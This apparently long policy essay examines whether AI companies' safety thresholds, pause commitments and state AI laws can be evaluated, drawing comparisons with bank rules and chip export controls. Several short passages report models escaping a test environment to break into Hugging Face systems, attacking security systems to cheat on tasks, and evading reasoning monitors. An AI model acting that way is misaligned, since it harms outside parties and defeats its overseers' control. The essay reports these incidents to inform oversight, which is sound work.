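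Now suppose the official can set the rule aside but incurs a penalty of 5 for doing so. In an ordinary year, the official would like to move from 7 to 5 and values that at 4, so the penalty is enough to prevent it. In the emergency, the official would like to move from 7 to 0 and values that at 49, so the official accepts the penalty. The official goes two steps too far in the emergency, so the loss that year is 4, plus 5 for the penalty. Averaged over ten years, the loss is 0.9 a year, well below the loss under either alternative. Without the penalty, the official would set the rule aside every year, and the rule would make no difference.

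*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, by Ambrus and Egorov, corrects the savings model in a way that supports this idea. It shows that the best commitment can include what economists call money burning, where someone gives up resources without benefiting anyone, even when that person's need is greatest. The waste is worthwhile because it discourages people from exaggerating their needs. For an AI company, the equivalent burden could be a duty to publish its reasons and submit to an outside investigation. METR's sample clause would impose a burden of this kind by making a developer tell the authorities that its work is no longer safe.

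American law, for example, normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which usually puts deposits above $250,000 at risk. The law allows an exception if following this rule would endanger the wider financial system. On 12 March 2023, the treasury secretary used the exception for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank after the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve unanimously recommended it. GAO reports that protecting the uninsured deposits accounted for about $19.2 billion of the estimated $22.5 billion cost of the two failures.

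Evaluators can answer the compliance question here, because the law specifies who must agree and requires GAO to review every use. The action question is much harder. Officials believed that more banks would have suffered runs without the guarantee, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A comparison with failures where officials did not use the exception would be badly confounded, because emergencies differ from ordinary times. On the regime question, large depositors may now expect a rescue and take less care about where they put their money. The law requires banks to repay the cost through special charges, but the officials who make the decision don't pay any of it.

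A badly written exception can remove most of a rule's value to evaluators. If a company may set its threshold aside in "exceptional circumstances" that it defines, no release can break the rule. The Bank of England did better with the three conditions that would have ended its 2013 promise early. One was that its monetary committee expected inflation of 2.5 percent or more in 18 to 24 months' time, which is specific but relies on the committee's own forecast. Another was a threat to financial stability, which a separate committee would judge. An evaluator could check whether that committee had declared a threat, without trusting the people who had made the promise.

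### Scheduled reviews

A regulator can also set dates in advance for reconsidering a rule. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years, with a faster route for emergencies. The delay would make it hard for officials to rewrite a rule to suit the decision they currently face.

Fixing the date of a policy change in advance also makes before-and-after comparisons more reliable. Suppose AI incidents average 15 a year but vary between 10 and 20 by chance. A regulator that tightens its threshold after a year with 20 incidents will probably see fewer the next year, even if the new threshold does nothing. If it had chosen the date three years earlier, the year before the change would be no more likely to be bad than good. Inquiries held only after disasters also draw on an unrepresentative sample. The 1991 banking law requires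 inspectors general to review failures that cause large losses, so reviewers see many banks for which the triggers came too late and few for which they came in time.

AI companies would need shorter intervals than two years. A company could review its thresholds every six months and, for one round, apply both the old and new versions to the same models. If a model would have needed safeguards under the old threshold but doesn't under the new one, outsiders could see that the difference came from the new rule. The company would have to keep running the old tests and publish both sets of results.

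Reviews are also of little use if nobody has to act on them, as the long delay over bank triggers shows. A regulator could write the rule so that a stricter threshold takes effect on the review date unless the regulator publishes its reasons for keeping the old one. Delay would then work against those who want to leave the rule alone, and each renewal would add a dated statement of why the regulator thought the rule still worked.

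## What AI companies' safety frameworks have shown

Anthropic has revised its safety framework eight times since September 2023. OpenAI rewrote its own in April 2025 and promised another rewrite in August 2026. Most practical experience with precommitted AI policies comes from these documents and what the companies did under them. This evidence is limited because only about a dozen companies have a framework, there is no comparison group of similar companies without one, and most of the accounts come from the companies themselves.

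### From a test to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a typical sequence. Before a release, staff run automated tests. OpenAI chooses a score for each test beforehand, and a model that achieves it may have reached a threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, which either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or orders slower and more expensive tests, such as laboratory trials. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this and how well they work. The group then recommends whether to release the model, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

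In OpenAI's framework, only the automated tests depend on a preset number. The committee also uses what the company calls "holistic judgment", so it can order more tests after a high score and still conclude that the model is below the threshold.

Some of the wording in OpenAI's framework is more exact than in others. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so it can't pick a convenient comparison after the test. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the threshold could mean helping 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. It makes a similar complaint about the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Because OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently", outsiders can check that it reached a conclusion but not whether the conclusion met a standard.

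### Anthropic's early promises

Anthropic built the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on if-then commitments. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied each level to what a model could do. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because it didn't yet know what safeguards such capable models would need. The policy's commitment to pause covered both development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

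In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had changed the tasks in a test of how well models work independently without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to give warning, as promised, while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger.

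Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. This is easy to believe of a three-day delay but harder to assess for the weak tests, which could have missed a dangerous ability. Still, if a company had promised only to test its models "regularly", a three-day delay would not have counted as a breach.

Anthropic then relaxed the rules it had found hard to follow. It extended the interval to six months, dropped the fixed margin and stopped specifying tests in advance. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives sensible reasons. The short interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing, and the most accurate tests changed too quickly for the board to approve them beforehand. But the changes left fewer exact commitments for the next reviewer to check.

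In May 2025, Anthropic activated its safeguards for ASL-3, the first level that required it to add substantially stronger ones. On 14 May, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, whereas the earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick for getting round the filters than from theft. Both versions are public, so anyone can see that Anthropic lowered the standard in the same month it began to apply it, but not whether the company would have failed the earlier version.

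### Models that neither pass nor fail

When Anthropic assessed the policy in February 2026, it reported that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but its results were also ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

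When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. This is cautious, but it makes the decision depend on the quality of the tests as much as on the model. A company with poor tests may have to safeguard a harmless model, and could later remove the safeguards because its tests had improved, even though the model had not changed. Safeguarding every doubtful model also leaves no models near the threshold without the stronger safeguards, so a regression discontinuity analysis would have no comparison group.

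### A pause that depends on competitors

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. It concluded that ambiguous results made a weak case for action, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also doubted that it could meet the higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined these levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

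Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Under version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, the company has to delay its most capable models in only two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
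- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a careless competitor is close behind, neither condition holds and Anthropic doesn't have to delay, though it may still choose to. Anthropic most wanted to prepare for this situation because it believes that a careful company that paused alone could leave the world less safe. Both conditions are difficult for outsiders to evaluate because they depend on Anthropic's private view of other companies' plans and precautions. Anthropic expects that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement. Under the original policy, an outsider needed to know only about Anthropic's own models and safeguards.

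Version 3 also adds requirements that outsiders can check. Anthropic must publish its risk reports on schedule and record changes to the policy. About once a year, it must hire a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures. The review does not cover what the policy achieved.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress

Anthropic's most troublesome threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, the company considers it crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have to do with automation. The policy gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computing power and improve their methods enough to get 3 times as much from each unit. The total gain is

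3 × 3 = 9-fold

Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of

9 × 9 = 81-fold

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the "doubling" in its threshold referred to the speed of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it had to decide whether to compare that speed with past progress or with what progress would have been without AI tools. Suppose progress would have slowed to a 3-fold gain per year without the tools, but the tools keep it at 9-fold. Two years at the slower rate would give the same 9-fold gain, so the tools have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because progress would be no faster than before and might well continue at the same rate. Someone who compared progress with and without the tools would have concluded from the same facts that the threshold had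 been crossed.

Outside reviewers could not settle the matter either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive data that Anthropic had not published. METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two statements that Anthropic made a day apart. On 9 November, in the technical report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, it told the US securities regulator that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. The policy allows for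 this because its threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

A trigger based on expectations can give earlier warning than one based on results, and late warning was the main weakness of the bank capital rule. But outsiders need to know when the company first formed the expectation. Anthropic could fix this by publishing a monthly forecast of when progress would double. An evaluator could then check whether the company made its announcement when the forecast changed or waited for a convenient time.

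### Pressure on self-assessment

A company that has promised to pause when a model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, has described pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Even honest staff will probably look harder for flaws in evidence that could stop the company's main project for months. The argument against binding commitments is that they distort the risk assessments they depend on, whereas a company that only has to publish its assessment can be frank.

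Anthropic's record fits this argument but is weak evidence for it. In February 2026, while the old policy was still in force, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. It admitted that ruling this out had become harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". In November, when crossing the threshold no longer triggered an automatic pause, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. But by then its models had improved and it had changed the threshold's definition. METR also doubted an assessment that Anthropic made after dropping its old commitment to pause, so loosening the commitment did not end disagreement about the threshold.

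The same pressure could instead be a reason for companies to keep the commitment and let an outside assessor judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. The assessor would have less to lose from an unwelcome answer, but would need deep access, as METR had, and an income that doesn't depend on the company. Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review if a risk report covers models above the research threshold and its public version leaves out important information. The reviewers publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the decision.

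Another solution is for a company to take the required action before deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, much like the report it would have had to publish if the model had crossed. Staff therefore had little to gain from deciding that the model was below the threshold. A company can easily do this when the required action is a report, but it can hardly do so when the action is a long pause.

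Who does the assessing also matters. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its dedicated team for this work in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What OpenAI promised at the Critical level

OpenAI's framework has a Critical level above the High level for each kind of danger. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans to release it.

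Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't contain such a standard. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

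OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a simpler rule. The company could develop a model further only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, and release it only if that risk was "medium" or lower.

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other company and share information to support that claim. Outsiders could check the announcement more easily than Anthropic's conditions for a pause, though they would still have to rely on OpenAI's estimate of the risk.

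### Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused any work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and tests.

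On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra projects were still on hold and that the company would change its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. In tests by experts, the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and taken full control of an operating system, using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI released Astra two days after the classification, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

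The table compares these events with the framework.

| 2025 framework | Astra |
|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | OpenAI tightened security and testing from 7 August, before it classified the model |
| Halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards of a Critical standard | It paused some work and continued the rest under stricter controls |
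| Have sufficient safeguards during development and before release | It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and judged the safeguards sufficient for release on 1 September |
| Update the framework before any model becomes Critical (an expectation, not a commitment) | It promised an update on 18 August but released Astra under the old framework |
| Lower the requirements because of a competitor only after a public announcement | It announced no such change |
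| Publish the tests, the results and the reasons for release | It published summaries before the release and a technical report with it |

The halt is the hardest item to judge. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". But the framework requires a halt. OpenAI could reply that the halt applies only to models it has classified as Critical, and that it had specified the safeguards by 1 September. A critic could still object that OpenAI has described what it did for Astra without publishing a general Critical standard.

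The framework also sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is Critical once the company "cannot rule out" that it is. OpenAI took 25 days to decide, and restarted its largest training run on day 21. A company could avoid the halt by leaving a model unclassified until its safeguards were ready. Nothing shows that OpenAI did so, and it reported "great cost and delays" from the stricter security. A future version could prevent this by treating every model as Critical from the day the company can't rule it out.

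OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the promised revision by early December 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it released in November, is an overview of its safeguards from research to release. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks. Three months later, as a model was reaching the highest threshold, it decided to rewrite the framework. The central banks had abandoned their unemployment thresholds at a similar point, but OpenAI at least classified Astra under the old threshold first.

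### The threshold and the Hugging Face breach

The Critical threshold may not explain everything OpenAI did that summer. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed model, but not Astra.

OpenAI says that immediately after the breach it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to make those systems more secure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated the unnamed model. OpenAI says the finding on 7 August led it to apply its strictest security level to work with Astra and to monitor all of Astra's work with tools. The earlier monitoring rule had covered only training and tests.

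OpenAI attributed its slower pace, including the hold on its largest training run, to both developments together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described the new measures as part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach. An evaluator therefore can't tell how long OpenAI would have held that run if only one of the developments had happened.

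The breach also exposed a weakness in the threshold, because serious harm came before the strictest trigger applied, as with the bank capital rule. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical, and its monitoring at the time did not cover every training or test run in which models used tools.

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work, while Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. This difference is weak evidence of which framework works better, because the incidents were not alike. OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment, whereas Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access.

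### Restrictions without a threshold

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, which its policy permitted but did not require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force for most of that month, had just made explicit that the company was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Outsiders could still examine the facts behind the decision. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Epoch AI reached this finding without a threshold, and it supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusual.

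Critics of the Astra release can compare each half of OpenAI's definition with the test results. Epoch AI could not check Anthropic's decision in this way because there was no published cyber threshold to compare it with.

In November, Anthropic made a larger decision of the same kind. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called its recent steps "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and presented them as a first move towards rules he wants legislators to adopt for the whole industry. Anthropic had said 20 days earlier that it had met its research threshold, so the two events may be connected. But a voluntary pause has no trigger that outsiders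 can point to if they think the company should have acted in August, when METR believes it may already have crossed the threshold.

### Scoring companies against their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on eight promises they made to the US government, beginning in 2023. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric for each promise and gave points for behaviour that the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest on protecting models from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

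Another team can repeat the comparison by applying the same rubric and see where its scores differ. But the rubric counts only public evidence, so a company that keeps its excellent security secret gets the same zero as one with no security. The promises were also much vaguer than a capability threshold, so the researchers had to decide what keeping them would involve. A company that disagrees with its score can dispute the rubric as well as the facts.

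Anthropic's newer public goals are easier to evaluate. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such workarounds. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Much like a preregistered test, the goal included a measure of success, a comparison group and a date. The remaining weakness is that Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

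### Evidence on whether the safeguards work

The companies have published much less about what their safeguards prevent. OpenAI's most useful evidence comes from the Hugging Face breach. After retesting the case, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards it was then using for customers would have stopped the attack if they had been running in the test environment. This was a direct attempt to estimate the safeguards' effect, though OpenAI was testing its own safeguards. The test also didn't involve the Critical threshold, and a company without any framework could have run it if it had kept detailed logs.

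OpenAI also compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, people used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests and Sol refused 59 percent, so the share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 percent. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

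1 − 0.915^10 = 0.59

Repeated attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has filters and monitoring to catch some of what the model doesn't refuse, so the figure can't be converted into a number of attacks prevented.

In another test, modelled on the breach, OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But Astra differed from Sol in its training data, training methods and abilities, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors that read this reasoning when instructed to. This monitoring, one of the safeguards that OpenAI extended because of Astra's abilities, may therefore work less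 well on Astra than on earlier models.

None of this measures harm outside the laboratory, and neither company has released similar models without the safeguards for comparison. A comparison would be easier when a company restricts access to particular functions. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first and planned to admit more defenders later. If it chose the order at random from a list of suitable applicants, it could compare how many flaws the early and late groups fixed and how often their accounts were misused.

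### Effects of having a framework

Anthropic's assessment of its own policy is the most detailed first-hand account of how policies fixed in advance compare with case-by-case decisions. Anthropic credits the policy with making safeguards a requirement for launching models, which gave staff a reason to build them sooner. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that governments later began to require such documents by law. But Anthropic admits that the thresholds did not produce the agreement about AI risks it had hoped for. This admission makes the rest of the account somewhat more believable, because a company that wanted only to praise its policy would probably have left it out.

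The claim that Anthropic influenced other companies is still hard to verify. METR published its general proposal in the same month as Anthropic's first policy, and OpenAI's framework followed in December 2023, so all three may have been responding to the same worries. Amodei also argues that competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices after losing job candidates to it. Researchers could check this by comparing when each practice spread with what candidates told the companies they turned down, but Amodei gives only a general account.

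A framework might also do harm by encouraging staff to find that a model is below a threshold, or by leading a company to do only what the document requires. Evaluators have no comparison group like the one in Malawi, but they could still learn a little from whether a company's work on dangers with a threshold moves faster than its work on dangers without one. Anthropic long had no cyber threshold, so evaluators could make this comparison if the company published when it began each safeguard and how many people worked on it.

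Dated goals could provide evidence too, if companies also record how hard they expect the goals to be. When Anthropic set its goal for testing its filters, it had "moderate confidence" of success, and it finished almost three months early. It may have worked harder because the goal was public, or the goal may have been easier than it thought. Outsiders can't tell which from one goal. But if a company gave itself a 60 percent chance on each of ten unrelated goals, the probability of meeting them all would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent, if its estimates were right. If it did meet them all, outsiders could conclude that the company had underestimated itself or was choosing easier goals than it admitted.

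## What thresholds in AI law allow evaluators to learn

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Whether the law covers a company depends on how much computation it uses to train its models, and the European Union and New York use similar thresholds. These laws make it easier to check whether companies keep their promises, but they cover so few models that evaluators will struggle to tell whether the requirements prevent any harm.

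### The triggers in late 2026

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (additions, multiplications and similar steps) to train it. The developer then has to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission can also decide case by case that a model poses a systemic risk, regardless of how much computation its training used.

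California's SB 53 has two cutoffs, according to the copy of its text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Only developers of these models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework, but smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each model and report critical safety incidents.

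New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two cutoffs. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026, with some additional requirements, according to KPMG (2026).

There is no comparable federal law. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they thought obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard".

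| Law | Score and cutoff | Main duties | Data for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, prevent theft | A list of covered models, which the Commission has to publish; other documents go mainly to regulators |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the full duties | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | Frameworks and model reports; anonymised incident totals each year from 2027 |
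| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state | Frameworks and model reports; anonymised incident totals each year from 2028 |

Both states exempt individual incident reports from their public records laws. If California announces three incidents one year and two the next, outsiders won't know which models were involved or what safeguards they had, so they can't compare the incidents.

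Both states also define a critical safety incident narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) as an incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test meant to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face under this definition.

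European officials don't seem to have had better information about the break-in. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, the Chinese business news service Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026 and can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

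### How many models an evaluator needs

In the earlier example of 200 AI models, safeguards cut the incident rate from 25 to 12.5 percent. Suppose evaluators want an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of that size at the usual 5 percent level of significance. The number of models they need on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. This gives

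7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.1094) ÷ 0.0156 ≈ 149

Even the invented regulator, with 100 models on each side, would have had only a 63 percent chance of detecting the effect.

This calculation assumes that a lottery decides which models get safeguards. Evaluators need more models if a cutoff decides, because the safeguarded models are then also the ones with high scores, and it is hard to separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the score. The number goes up by a factor of

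1 ÷ (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in treatment that a straight line in the score can explain. If scores are evenly spread and the cutoff is in the middle, R² is 0.75. The evaluator then needs four times as many models, or about 600 on each side.

There are far fewer real models than this, though counts vary. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) reports 12, citing April data from Epoch AI, while the same site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports more than 30 a month later. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 in 2025, so the figure of 12 probably uses a narrower definition. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the European cutoff in the coming months.

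Fewer models exceed the American cutoff of 10^26. Probably no more than a dozen or so developers also meet the revenue test. New York will have an official count once those developers have registered.

With 15 models on each side, evaluators would have about a 14 percent chance of detecting the halved incident rate. The result would be statistically significant only if they estimated a fall of at least 28 percentage points, more than twice the true fall, so any significant benefit they reported would be greatly exaggerated.

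Serious incidents are also likely to be much rarer than in the example. To detect a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, evaluators would need about 4,700 models on each side of the threshold.

### What evaluators can do with a few models

Evaluators can answer the compliance question without a large sample because they can check every developer. If 3 out of 12 developers publish a changed framework late, a quarter of them broke the rule, with no sampling error. California and New York make this check fairly easy. A large developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. It can redact sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026),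 so there will be staff responsible for comparing the documents.

For the action question, evaluators could measure each model repeatedly. But twelve monthly measurements of one model are worth less than one measurement each of twelve models, because a model that is easy to misuse in March will probably still be easy to misuse in April. With m measurements per model and a correlation of ρ between them, the equivalent number of independent measurements is

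total measurements ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Thirty models measured monthly for a year yield 360 measurements. If measurements of the same model have a correlation of 0.6, these carry about as much information as 47 independent measurements (360 ÷ 7.6). Repeated measurements are more useful for comparing a model with itself before and after a change in its safeguards, because the model's permanent characteristics cancel out.

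A developer could get a much larger sample by switching on a new filter for a random half of its accounts. If one account in 1,000 would be used for a serious misuse attempt without the filter, the developer would need about 47,000 accounts in each group to detect that the filter halved that rate. Large AI companies have far more users than that, but none of these laws requires them to run such a trial.

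Near misses, such as a theft that security staff stop halfway, could also help evaluators. Suppose all covered models together cause two serious incidents a year and a new duty halves that number. Evaluators would need about 24 years of data before the change and another 24 after it to detect the drop. If there were also 40 near misses a year and the duty halved those too, they would need only about 14 months on each side. This assumes that near misses and serious incidents have similar causes and that developers look equally hard for near misses throughout, since a company that improves its monitoring will find more of them even if its models have become safer. The state laws define incidents too narrowly to include most near misses.

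The European duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and New York's begin in January 2027. These different start dates are of limited help to evaluators because the same few companies sell the same models in all three places. A company that improves its security for California improves it for New York as well, so there is no unaffected group of similar companies to compare against.

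Evaluators could still study the requirements that differ. New York requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, so California could check whether companies also report to it faster from 2027. The states would learn more if they pooled their reports. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests doing this through a platform that financial regulators already use.

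### Chips that fit under the limit

American export controls on AI chips show how much outsiders can learn about avoidance from a handful of products. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that met two conditions. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers the chip works with. For Nvidia's A100 chip, it was

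624 × 8 = 4,992

The A100 also exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia later made a similar version of its next chip, the H100, and called it the H800.

The department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition on data exchange, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added limits on density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips scoring at least 2,400 came under the controls if their density was 1.6 or more, and those scoring at least 1,600 if it was 3.2 or more. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 were just under the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds.

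Anyone could see how Nvidia had responded to the rule, without a statistical test, by comparing the published limits with the specifications of the special versions it had made for one country. The A800 also showed which part of the rule had failed, since Nvidia had reduced only the chip's data transfer rate. Officials removed the condition on that rate a year later.

The chips' specifications don't show how the controls affected Chinese AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. The 2022 rule had therefore left China with a chip good enough to train a strong model. But no one can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited H100s, or without the H800.

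The government later made some decisions case by case. In April 2025, it told Nvidia by letter that the H20 also needed a licence, along with any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speed. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the licensed sales. Outsiders could see each decision, but they had no published limit they could have used to predict it or to check whether it was consistent with the last one.

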